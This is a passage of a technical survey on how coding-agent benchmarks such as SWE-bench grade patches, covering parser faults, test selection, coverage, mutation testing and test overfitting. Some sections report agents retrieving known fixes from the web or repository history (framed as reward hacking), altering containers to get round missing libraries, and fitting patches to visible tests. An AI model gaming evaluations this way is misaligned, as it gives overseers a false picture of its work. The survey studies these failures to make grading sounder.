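|---|---|---|
| `test_year` | Passed | Passed |
| `test_leap_day` | Failed | A failure for "Regression test", which the next result replaced |
| `test_week` | Passed | A pass for "Regression test" |
| `test_month` | Passed | Nothing |

Suppose all four tests pass with the gold patch, which doesn't print the extra message. The parser then records passes for `test_year`, "Regression test" and `test_month`. A harness that counts missing tests as failures would report one newly failed test, `test_month`. The count is right, but the test that failed is `test_leap_day`. If the agent had left out its message, the harness would have reported no failures and accepted a patch that mishandles 29 February.

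SWE-bench's parser for Django made this kind of mistake on one task, where it recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (*UTBoost*, 2025) discovered this while correcting parser errors that affected more than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In SWE-Bench Pro, the parser for Jest, a JavaScript test runner, dropped failures or assigned tests to the wrong file on 47 tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, it also cut test titles off at the first parenthesis, which would merge any two tests whose titles differ only after that point.

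### Weak output checks in early repair research

Some harnesses check only the exit code instead of individual test results. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means success. This practice was a large part of the problem with the early program repair results. Qi and colleagues recompiled the programs with the archived patches from GenProg, RSRepair and AE, ran them on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones.

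| System | Patches checked | Correct output on every test input |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 |
| AE | 54 | 27 |

Qi and colleagues call a check a weak proxy if it tests for something less than correct output. For libtiff, a library for reading and writing images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code zero, so a patched tool could write a ruined image and still pass. Of GenProg's 155 accepted patches for libtiff, 137 produced wrong output on at least one test.

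In the PHP tests, the patched interpreter helped to judge the results, and the harness read only the exit code from the operating system's status report. A crash could leave the exit code at zero, so the harness could count it as a success. When the researchers ran the tests properly, only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches passed them all.

The researchers then repaired the checks, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg found 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests for those, GenProg found no more.

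### Checking that the intended tests ran

A harness can avoid many parsing errors by giving each test a full identifier (its file, class, function and any parameters) and having the test runner write results to a structured file. If a task's fail-to-pass list names a whole test file, any flaky or unrelated failure in that file will cause a correct patch to be rejected. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 tasks for this reason.

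The harness should also check that the expected number of tests ran. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier code, a step gets no credit if the build fails, if fewer tests run than the task declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit. An agent therefore can't pass by preventing tests from running. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping test identifiers, individual results and logs so that a reviewer can tell a skipped test from one that passed.

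Restoring the official test files before grading stops an agent from weakening them and also prevents conflicts with honest work. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a change to configuration settings, and any correct patch also had to update an example file that the official test patch edited. The old harness kept the agent's version of that file, so the test patch could not be applied and the harness could not grade the work. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this fault. Dan and colleagues' revised harness restores every file that the test patch touches. It also deletes Python's saved compiled files, because outdated ones had sometimes caused the harness to test the base version's code.

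Grading in the container where the agent worked can wrongly pass some solutions and wrongly fail others. Some agents that couldn't download a library altered their container to get around the problem. Their solutions passed there but failed when Dan and colleagues applied only the patch to a fresh copy. In 13 other runs, an agent had rebuilt part of a project with a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, and the grader crashed on the result.

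As a final check, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the gold patch passes and an empty patch fails on all 642 tasks. This catches broken environments and useless tests, but it would not have caught the library store that suited only the gold patch.

### Removing the known fix from the environment

CAIS found with SWE-Bench Pro that an agent can look up the gold patch if the repository's history still contains later commits. Comparing test results cannot detect this copying, because a copy of the gold patch passes every test that the gold patch passes. The score would then measure the agent's ability to find the answer as well as its ability to write one.

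Jain's 2026 report for the AI code editor company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how often agents retrieve the known fix. An AI auditor read the records of 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. Across all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the repository's history in 9%.

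Jain then repeated the benchmark with the history removed and the network closed except for package downloads.

| Model | Standard set-up | History removed, network restricted | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The drop was less than one point for the older Opus 4.6. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt, and the agent tried to find the fix more often when instructed to work without stopping.

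If the auditor was right, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), yet its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a model that had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

Cursor and CAIS restore the original history for grading, after the agent has finished. SWE-bench has since removed later commits from its images. Dan and colleagues go further by blocking all of the agent's network access except to the model. They reopen the network for grading because 32 tasks need to download something then. These controls do not stop a model from using fixes it memorised during training.

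## Running selected test files or the whole suite

Even with a sound environment, the evaluator has to decide which tests to run. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a generated patch can pass even if it breaks behavior that only tests in other files cover.

### How SWE-bench selects test files

Jimenez and colleagues build each task's test command from the project's test runner and the paths of the files in the test patch. The runner executes every test in those files, both existing and newly added. The test patch usually edits one or two files, according to *SWT-Bench*, while the average SWE-bench project has about 3,000 non-test files. Some test files are very large, so the average task runs about 121 tests and the largest runs 9,459.

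The harness can count only the newly failed tests in the selected files. Adding more files can reveal further failures but can't remove any already found. Suppose the generated patch in the earlier worked example had passed both fail-to-pass tests, and its seven regressions were all in test files that the pull request didn't change. SWE-bench would count no newly failed tests and mark the task as resolved.

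The human developer's edits determine *S*, whatever the agent does. This works fairly well when the agent changes the same code as the developer. But an agent might fix the same bug by editing a helper function that much of the project calls, and SWE-bench would still run the same one or two test files.

### Reasons to run fewer tests

The most obvious reason to run only selected test files is running time. If a full suite takes 30 minutes, testing one agent's patches for 500 tasks takes 250 machine-hours. Chen and colleagues allow up to an hour for each test run in SWE-CI, where a single task can have 20 rounds. Running the whole suite is easier on a small project. Yan and Kjolstad do so for every patch in TensorBench, whose library has only 160 to 280 test functions, depending on the version.

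A larger suite also contains more flaky tests. If one test in every 1,000 is flaky and fails on 1% of runs, a selection of 50 tests will produce a false failure about once in 2,000 runs, and a suite of 10,000 tests will produce one about once in ten runs.

Most of the suite may also have little to do with the issue. *SWT-Bench* reports that existing tests covered 70% of the lines in the code to be patched, yet the gold patch changed the results of very few tests. This is a good reason to ignore most of the suite when checking whether a patch fixes the issue, but a weaker one when checking for regressions, because a generated patch can break tests that the gold patch didn't affect.

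*Multi-SWE-bench* uses the full test suite, although it takes longer to run than selected files. Its builders ran each project's suite on the base version, then with the test patch, and then with both the test and gold patches. They drew the task's tests from the whole suite instead of just the changed files.

### A full-suite rerun of 877 accepted patches

Wang and colleagues measured how many incorrect patches SWE-bench accepts because it runs only selected test files. They studied three tools from 2024 with published results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified: CodeStory's Midwit Agent, Learn-by-Interact, and OpenHands with its CodeAct 2.1 agent. They chose these tools because the developers had released their code, a technical report or both. SWE-bench had accepted 877 of the tools' patches, at most one per tool for each task.

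For each patch, the researchers applied the official test changes and collected every test file in the repository. They ran the files one after another with the generated patch and did the same with the gold patch. They counted a patch as incorrect if it newly failed at least one test, after the filtering described earlier for flaky tests (20 reruns with the gold patch) and coding conventions.

| Tool | Patches accepted by SWE-bench | Found incorrect by the full suite | Resolution rate before | Resolution rate after | Drop in percentage points |
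|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% | 5.2 |
| Learn-by-Interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% | 4.6 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% | 3.8 |

In total, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. The tests that caught them were in files that the pull request left unchanged. Those files were already in the base version, so the agents could have run them before submitting.

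*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps of five agents, including OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified. The agents often chose unsuitable regression tests, and most relied on simple command-line scripts with little support for testing or debugging.

Some of the 68 failures could still be due to flaky tests, because the researchers reran the suspect tests only with the gold patch. A test that fails on 5% of runs regardless of the patch would cause a false detection if it failed with the generated patch and passed all 21 times with the gold patch (the original run and 20 reruns). The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95^21, or about 1.7%. If every project had one such test, these tests would produce about 15 false detections among 877 patches. The researchers didn't report how common such tests were.

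There is some evidence that most of the detections were real. In a later manual review of 77 patches, Wang and colleagues judged all 11 that had failed the full suite to be incorrect. The reviewers could see the test results, so this check was not independent.

### The Django session task

One of CodeStory's 26 incorrect patches was for Django. Django keeps data about each visitor to a website in a session, which it encodes as text. Version 3.1 changed the format of that text. A company that upgrades its servers one at a time will run versions 3.0 and 3.1 together for a while, and both need to read the same sessions.

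Django had added a temporary setting, `DEFAULT_HASHING_ALGORITHM`, to help with this kind of upgrade. But one user reported that going back to version 3.0 still caused errors if people had logged in under 3.1. Felisiak explained in *Session data cannot be decoded during the transition to Django 3.1* that the setting was not enough because the session format had changed. He suggested using the old encoder whenever the setting was `'sha1'`. The pull request that fixed the problem became SWE-bench task django-13279.

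Django 3.1 could already read old sessions because its decoder tried the new format first and then fell back to `_legacy_decode`. The task was to write sessions in the old format too, which required an encoder whose output the old decoder could read.

CodeStory's patch included such an encoder and passed every test in the files that the pull request had changed. When Wang and colleagues ran the remaining test files, the patch failed a developer-written test of `_legacy_decode`. They concluded that the agent's encoder was probably incompatible with the existing decoder. The two must agree on every detail of the format, including the order of the parts and the characters that separate them. An encoder with one wrong detail can still return reasonable-looking text that the decoder can't read.

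If that diagnosis is right, the patch did not resolve the issue, because servers running the old version still could not have read the new sessions. Running the full suite can therefore reveal a failed fix as well as damage to unrelated features.

### Choosing which tests to leave out

Wang and colleagues recommend running all developer tests by default and excluding those that don't check how the software works, such as tests of coding conventions. A breach of convention doesn't show that the program behaves incorrectly, though a maintainer might insist on fixing it before merging a patch.

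An evaluator can identify most of the other unsuitable tests before looking at any generated patch, by running the suite with the gold patch repeatedly and once without a network. Choosing the exclusions then is better than waiting until a patch has failed, when the evaluator may be tempted to excuse the failure. Excluding a test leaves the behaviour it checks untested if no other test covers it.

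Wu and colleagues distinguish the claim that a patch passes a selected set of tests from the claim that it passes a broader regression suite. They recommend recording which tests the evaluator selected so that readers can tell which claim a score supports.

### Selecting tests by what a patch can affect

An evaluator can run only the tests that a patch could affect instead of the full suite. Software engineers call this regression test selection and have long used it to shorten test runs. Some tools record which files each test depends on, while others analyse which functions call one another.

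TDAD, the tool that Alonso and colleagues gave to agents, works this way. It reads a Python project without running it and maps the links between source code and tests. It matches files partly by name, so that `test_foo.py` goes with `foo.py`, and also follows imports and function calls. When an agent changes a file, the tool scores each linked test by

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

The weight depends on how the test is linked to the changed code, and the confidence reflects how reliable that kind of link is. With the default settings, the formula gives these scores:

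| Link to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test checks it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 | High |
| The test depends on the same file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 | Medium |
| The test reaches it through one to three function calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 | Medium |
| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 | Low |

If a test has several links, the tool keeps the highest score. It selects at most 50 tests by default, which suits an agent running a quick check. A grader should be more cautious, because the tool can miss a test that reaches the changed code through a fourth call or falls outside the top 50. Alonso and colleagues set the scores by judgement and then had an agent refine them, so they are not probabilities of failure.

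To grade a generated patch, the evaluator needs to run every test that either the generated patch or the gold patch could affect. Tests affected by the gold patch show whether the generated patch produces the required behaviour, and tests affected by the generated patch show whether that patch has broken anything. Any other test should give the same result with both patches, so a selection that includes every affected test gives the same verdict as the full suite in less time.

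This is hard to guarantee in Python, where a program can decide which function to call while it runs. An evaluator could run the full suite once per task, record which functions each test uses, and use that record to select tests for each generated patch. Wang and colleagues used similar recordings to choose functions for their generated tests. A record made before the agent's change can still miss effects, for example when the agent edits a configuration file that many tests read. Selecting tests by source file would probably have included the failing Django test, since the encoder and decoder are in the same file.

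### Regressions by agents from 2025 and 2026

The 7.8% figure describes agents from 2024 and may not hold for current ones. It is not directly comparable with the regression rates from TensorBench and SWE-CI, which include patches that failed the tests for the requested change. Wang and colleagues excluded such patches, which are probably more likely to break something else too. TensorBench's tasks also often involve shared parts of a compiler, where one mistake can affect many operations.

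*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* covers the most recent models. Its benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from 140 Python projects, and each agent attempted every chain eight times. After each request, the grader ran the hidden tests for all requests so far and recorded a regression if a previously passing test failed.

| Model | Chains with at least one regression |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.4% |
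| Claude Opus 5 | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 42.2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 37.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.8% |

Any of the 20 requests in a chain can cause a regression, so these rates are not comparable with a rate per patch. If every request carried the same independent risk *r*, the share of chains with a regression would be 1 − (1 − *r*)^20. The observed range of 22.9% to 42.8% would then correspond to a risk of about 1.3% to 2.8% per request. The real average is probably higher, because regressions are likely to cluster in the harder chains.

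The newer Claude models caused fewer regressions than the older ones in both TensorBench and BOBA, as did the newer GPT models in BOBA. Rerunning the full suite on current agents' accepted patches might therefore show that fewer than 7.8% are incorrect. But current agents also solve harder tasks, which may give them more chances to break something, so we can't tell whether the rate has risen or fallen without repeating the experiment.

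## What a passing test suite leaves unchecked

Wang and colleagues reran the full test suites, which could only catch faults that the developers had already written a test for. A generated patch can pass every test and still be wrong if no test runs the faulty code or the tests that run it don't check its result. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and mutation score estimates how well they check it.

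### Running a line without checking it

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that its tests run, and branch coverage is the share of its branches. An `if` statement has two branches, one for a true condition and one for a false condition, so a test suite can run every line without taking every branch. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) call line coverage one of the weaker measures, since running a line does not necessarily reveal an error in it.

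Suppose an agent writes a function that calculates delivery costs for an online shop. Delivery should cost 5 euros, plus 2 euros for each kilogram above 10, and express delivery should double the total.

```
def delivery_cost(weight, express):
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = cost + 2 * (weight - 10)
    if express:
        cost = cost * 3
    return cost
```

The sixth line triples the price instead of doubling it. The project has two tests for this function:

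```
assert delivery_cost(12, True) > 0
assert delivery_cost(4, False) == 5
```

The first test runs every line, including the faulty one, so line coverage is 100%. It takes two of the four branches, and the second test takes the other two, so branch coverage is also 100%. Both tests pass. The function charges 27 euros for a 12-kilogram express parcel that should cost 18, but the first test checks only that the price is positive. Changing `> 0` to `== 18` would expose the fault without changing either coverage figure.

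Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the agent had omitted express delivery, the same two tests would pass and cover every line and branch it wrote. An evaluator who uses coverage has to measure it on the generated patch, because that patch may contain branches that the gold patch lacks.

### Mutation score

Mutation testing checks the tests by planting faults in the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed condition. Each copy is a mutant, and the suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. These equivalent mutants don't count:

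mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that are not equivalent

Here are five mutants of the correct delivery function, the one that doubles the price.

| Change | Original two tests | First test changed to `== 18` |
|---|---|---|
| `cost = 5` becomes `cost = 6` | Killed | Killed |
| `weight > 10` becomes `weight >= 10` | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| `cost + 2 *` becomes `cost - 2 *` | Survives | Killed |
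| `if express` becomes `if not express` | Killed | Killed |
| `cost * 2` becomes `cost * 3` | Survives | Killed |
| Mutation score | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The second mutant is equivalent because a parcel of exactly 10 kilograms has no excess weight to charge for. The original tests have full coverage but a mutation score of only 50%, and one of the surviving mutants is the mistake the agent actually made.

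Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time, since the tool may have to rerun the suite for every mutant, and no algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants. Planted faults may also differ from real ones. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared the two on 357 real faults from five Java programs. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), a review, summarises the result as a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and detecting real faults, stronger than the correlation for line coverage. But small edits to correct code poorly imitate some mistakes an agent can make, such as misreading the issue.

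### How well coverage predicts fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether suites with higher coverage find more faults. They built 31,000 suites by drawing random subsets of 3 to 3,000 developer-written tests from each of five large Java programs. For each suite, they measured coverage and the share of mutants killed, treating any mutant that survived the program's full suite as equivalent to the original program.

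Kendall's τ is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage also ranks them by mutants killed, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. For line coverage, τ was between 0.81 and 0.95 in the five programs. However, larger suites tend to cover more code and kill more mutants. Among suites of equal size, τ fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft documents, and to roughly zero for Joda-Time, a date library.

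The researchers also calculated a second score that counts only mutants on lines the suite runs. This score more closely matches the delivery function problem, where the tests ran the faulty line but checked it badly. Among suites of equal size, coverage generally correlated weakly with this score, and branch coverage predicted it no better than line coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can point to undertested code, but high coverage does not show that a suite is effective.

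*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, was more favourable to coverage. It compared suites across many Java projects and found that line coverage best predicted how many mutants a suite killed. The stated reason for this design is that developers seldom choose among many suites for one program and usually want to judge the suite they have.

The later review by Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, co-written by one author from each of the two 2014 papers, argues that fixing the size of a suite gives misleading results. Coverage and size rise together, so holding size constant removes much of the variation in coverage and necessarily weakens its correlation with fault detection. Developers also write tests to exercise a feature, expose a bug or reach code that nothing else runs, rather than choosing a suite size and then picking tests at random.

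The review also criticises studies of whether a suite detects one particular fault. Because the result is yes or no, the standard correlation cannot reach 1. If 90% of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible value is about 0.58, which a reader might take for a moderate relationship. This objection does not directly apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants killed, but the one about suite size does.

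Neither side's results let an evaluator convert a coverage figure into a probability that a patch is correct. Coverage is more useful for finding untested code. If no official test runs a line the agent added, passing the suite is no evidence that the line works. Even when a test does run the line, the evaluator still needs to check what the test asserts.

### What a number of passes could show

A long list of passing tests would put a limit on how often a program fails if the tests were a random sample of real use. Suppose the program gives a wrong result on a fraction *p* of the inputs that users enter. If a tester draws *n* of those inputs at random and fully checks each result, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for repeated runs of a flaky test.

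With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. After 300 passes, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* passes, the tester finds the limit by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*. Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

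| Passes, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Too few passes to use it |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 52 | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Even if the 52 tests in a typical SWE-bench task were random draws from real use, code that passed them all could still fail more than 5% of the time. Only one test checks the fix, and under the same assumption, code that passed it could still fail on up to 95% of the inputs that the fix concerns.

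The limit doesn't apply to developer tests, because they are not random draws. They can reveal more or less than the same number of random tests. A developer who writes a test for 29 February checks a date that a random sample would include about once in 1,461 draws, so one well-chosen test can reveal more than hundreds of random ones. But fifty tests with similar inputs may reveal little more than the first, and an assertion such as `> 0` will pass with most wrong results.

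The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the patch because it passed. An agent that can run the tests and keeps trying until they pass violates this assumption. If each wrong patch independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

### Weak tests in SWE-bench

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate of how many wrong patches SWE-bench accepts by reading the patches themselves. They studied SWE-agent running on GPT-4, an early coding agent that was then at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard. Of the 286 patches listed as resolved in its published results, they confirmed from the test logs that 251 had passed every test. Three of the researchers independently compared each of the 251 with the gold patch and the issue, and the whole group discussed disagreements.

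| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Changed different files or functions from the gold patch | 9 | 3.59% |
| Solution already given in the issue or its comments | 82 | 32.67% |
| Correct, but different from the gold patch | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and handled more cases than the gold patch | 15 | 5.98% |

The researchers attribute the 78 patches in the first three rows (31.08%) to weak tests. One incomplete fix was for a Django safety check that stops certain code from running inside an event loop, which Python uses to switch between tasks in one thread. The generated patch passed the tests even though it left out two cases that the gold patch handled, where no loop exists and where the loop is not running.

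The 31.08% depends on the researchers' reading of the code, and they didn't have to produce an input on which each patch failed. Their example of an incorrect fix, for a Django set that remembers the order of its items, may behave identically to the gold patch. They object that it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. But if the gold patch uses Python's built-in `reversed` function, it also produces only the keys, because that is all `reversed` returns for a dictionary. A change to a different file isn't necessarily wrong either, although only nine patches are in that row.

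The paper gives two corrected resolution rates, 3.97% in the abstract and 5.49% in the main text, down from 12.47%. Judging by the arithmetic, the higher rate still counts the 35 patches whose logs did not confirm a pass. Both rates exclude the 82 patches with leaked solutions, though those patches may well have worked. The 78 patches that the paper attributes to weak tests account for only 3.4 percentage points of the drop.

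Aleithan and colleagues found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, where they judged 25 of the agent's 112 accepted patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI's selection mainly removed tests that reject correct patches. The figures describe one agent from 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current agents.

### Writing code to pass visible tests

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a patch is correct if whoever wrote the patch used the test to write it. If they did not, a pass suggests that the patch also works on similar inputs, because a patch that works only on the tested input is unlikely to arise by chance. An agent that can see the test can write a patch for that input specifically. Even an agent that does not intend to cheat may stop working when the test passes, and passing then provides little evidence about the cases that the agent did not consider.

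Researchers call this test overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but predicts new data badly. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits the term "overfitting patch" to Smith, Barr and colleagues, who studied the problem in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2015). They had repair systems fix small student programs using one set of tests, then graded the patches on a second, independently developed set. Patches that passed the first set often failed tests in the second. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, patches generated with better tests also did better on the withheld tests, and patches by novice programmers overfitted too. Making the patches as small as possible did not remove the problem.

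Adding visible tests helps with some faults more than others. Wu and colleagues' UnsatGuided method gave a repair system extra, automatically generated tests. The resulting patches caused fewer regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes got better in two cases and worse in two. Tests generated by running the faulty program record what it already does, so they help preserve working behaviour but can also preserve the bug.

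### When the agent writes its own tests

Coding agents normally don't see the official tests for a new issue, so many write their own. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how far an agent can trust the tests it writes. They used the 449 tasks of *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024), a benchmark built from SWE-bench Verified that requires a system to write tests for an issue before it is fixed. For each task, Agentless generated a patch, and e-Otter++, using the same language model, generated a test from the issue and the base version of the code. They then ran the benchmark's withheld tests on the patches that had passed the generated test.

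| Model | Patches that passed the generated test | Failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |

When a patch failed its generated test, the researchers let the model revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. With Claude, 22 more patches then passed their generated tests, but 14 of those failed the withheld ones. Including the revised patches raised the overall failure rate to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. These patches came from tasks where the first patch and the generated test had disagreed, which were probably harder than average, so revision may not have caused the higher rate. Eight revised Claude patches passed the withheld tests, but one of them had already passed before revision. Revision also broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was only five correct patches.

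One task was to make Django's admin pages display stored JSON data as JSON text, with double quotation marks, instead of as a Python dictionary. The generated test checked only one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised patch passed this test by converting values to JSON, and it displayed a blank placeholder if the conversion failed. The patch failed the withheld test, which also included a dictionary that JSON can't represent and required the page to show its Python form. Nothing in the issue's example suggested this case, so an agent that took its test from the example was unlikely to think of it.

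Hiding the test code from the model helped little. In one version of the experiment, Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, with no test code or other debugging information. Eight of the 14 patches it revised successfully still failed the withheld tests. Repeated pass-or-fail results seem to be enough for a model to fit a patch to a test, so an evaluator who wants to keep the official tests as independent evidence should withhold their results as well as their code.

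Ahmed and colleagues also showed the models the official tests for the fix. Among the patches that passed those tests, 13 of 223 from Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%) broke existing behaviour that other tests checked. Visible tests for the fix therefore don't replace a separate check for regressions.

The study used models that are now old, and it did not separate bad tests from bad patches, so the generated tests may have caused many of the failures. Coverage was only slightly lower for patches that failed the withheld tests. The generated tests ran an average of 90% of the changed lines in those patches, compared with 95% in patches that passed.

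### Checking tests against many patches

A fail-to-pass test distinguishes the base version from the gold version, but a generated patch creates a third version, and the test may pass it when it is incorrect or fail it when it is correct.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how often this happens with tests written by current agents. They collected 82,579 generated patches for 619 tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro. Running the official tests labelled 27,749 of the patches correct and 54,830 incorrect. Agents then wrote a test suite for each task, and the researchers ran each suite on the base version, the gold patch and every generated patch for that task. They calculated four rates:

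- the share of tasks where the suite fails on the base version and passes with the gold patch
- the average share of incorrect patches that the suite rejects
- the average share of correct patches that it accepts
- the share of tasks where the suite reproduces the gold transition, rejects every incorrect patch and accepts every correct one

| Model | Gold transition reproduced | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All patches sorted correctly |
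|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 85.36% | 53.55% | 3.72% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's suites reproduced the gold transition on 59.29% of tasks but sorted every patch correctly on only 9.21%, or 57 tasks. They rejected a high share of incorrect patches, but also about half of the correct ones. Rejection rate alone is a poor measure because a suite that failed on everything would reject 100% of the incorrect patches. Claude Opus 5 was better at reproducing the gold transition and accepting correct patches, but scored lower in the last column. The differences between the top three models in that column are too small to establish which is best.

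The last column is a very strict measure because a suite fails a task if it misjudges even one of the generated patches, which average 133 per task. A suite that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all 133 correctly only about 26% of the time. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks whose gold transition the agents found easy to reproduce. The 9.21% therefore shows that reproducing the gold transition is weak evidence of a good test, but it doesn't mean 91% of agent-written suites are useless.

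GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test for an issue in Caddy, a web server that could not start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several network addresses. The test failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that those tests reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. Overall, it rejected 66.2% of the incorrect patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

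The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses either, so the official tests may be at fault there. This limits the whole benchmark, because its labels come from the official tests. If those tests accept a wrong patch, a generated test that rejects it loses credit. An AI audit followed by human review removed tasks with visibly weak or overly specific official tests, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

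### Testing the tests with deliberately wrong patches

An evaluator can also check official tests by writing patches that should fail them. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu et al., 2026) uses wrong patches this way to grade tests written by agents. A test earns credit only if it passes with the gold patch and fails with every "bad patch" for the task. Most bad patches are failed repair attempts by small language models, and some are gold patches to which another model has added a common bug. No agent scored above 25.0% in any of the three programming languages.

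*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 36 tasks from merged pull requests to three projects for training and running large AI models. In 24 of the tasks, no official assertion checks whether the change computes the right numbers. Fifteen of the pull requests were meant to save time, memory or communication between processors, but in 13 of those the official tests never check the saving, so an agent could leave out the optimisation and still pass.

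To close these gaps, an AI agent first writes adversarial patches, which pass the official tests but break something that the pull request promised. It then writes extra tests, which the researchers call hidden probes, and keeps revising both until they meet these conditions:

| Version of the project | Required result |
|---|---|
| Gold patch | Every probe passes three times in a row |
| Base version | Every probe fails |
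| Hollow patch, in which every function added by the pull request exists but raises an error | Every probe fails |
| Each adversarial patch | Every probe fails, and the patch does at least as well as the gold patch on the official tests |

The hollow patch exposes tests that check only whether a new function exists. The adversarial patches expose subtler weaknesses. The test `delivery_cost(12, True) > 0` fails with a hollow version of the function but passes with the version that triples the price. One pull request in the benchmark changed a program to send only the model weights that had changed since the last update. An adversarial patch sent 65,536 values when only 655 had changed. The receiving program still ended up with the right weights, so checking the final values would not have revealed the problem. The probe instead counts the values sent.

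Six models each attempted all 36 tasks, and 102 of the 216 submissions passed every official test. The probes rejected 33 of those 102 (32%). GPT-6 Sol passed the official tests on all seven tasks from verl, a reinforcement learning library, but passed the probes on only three of them. The probes were particularly useful for catching faults in data that persists between function calls, such as caches and counters. Of the 35 submissions with such faults, 15 failed only the probes, because the official tests mostly check the result of a single call.

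The agents' own tests had similar gaps. In 94 recorded runs, the agents wrote 5,532 assertions, and fewer than 2% checked time, memory or other resource use. Eleven of those runs produced a patch that failed a resource check, and the agent had written an assertion about resources in only one of the eleven.

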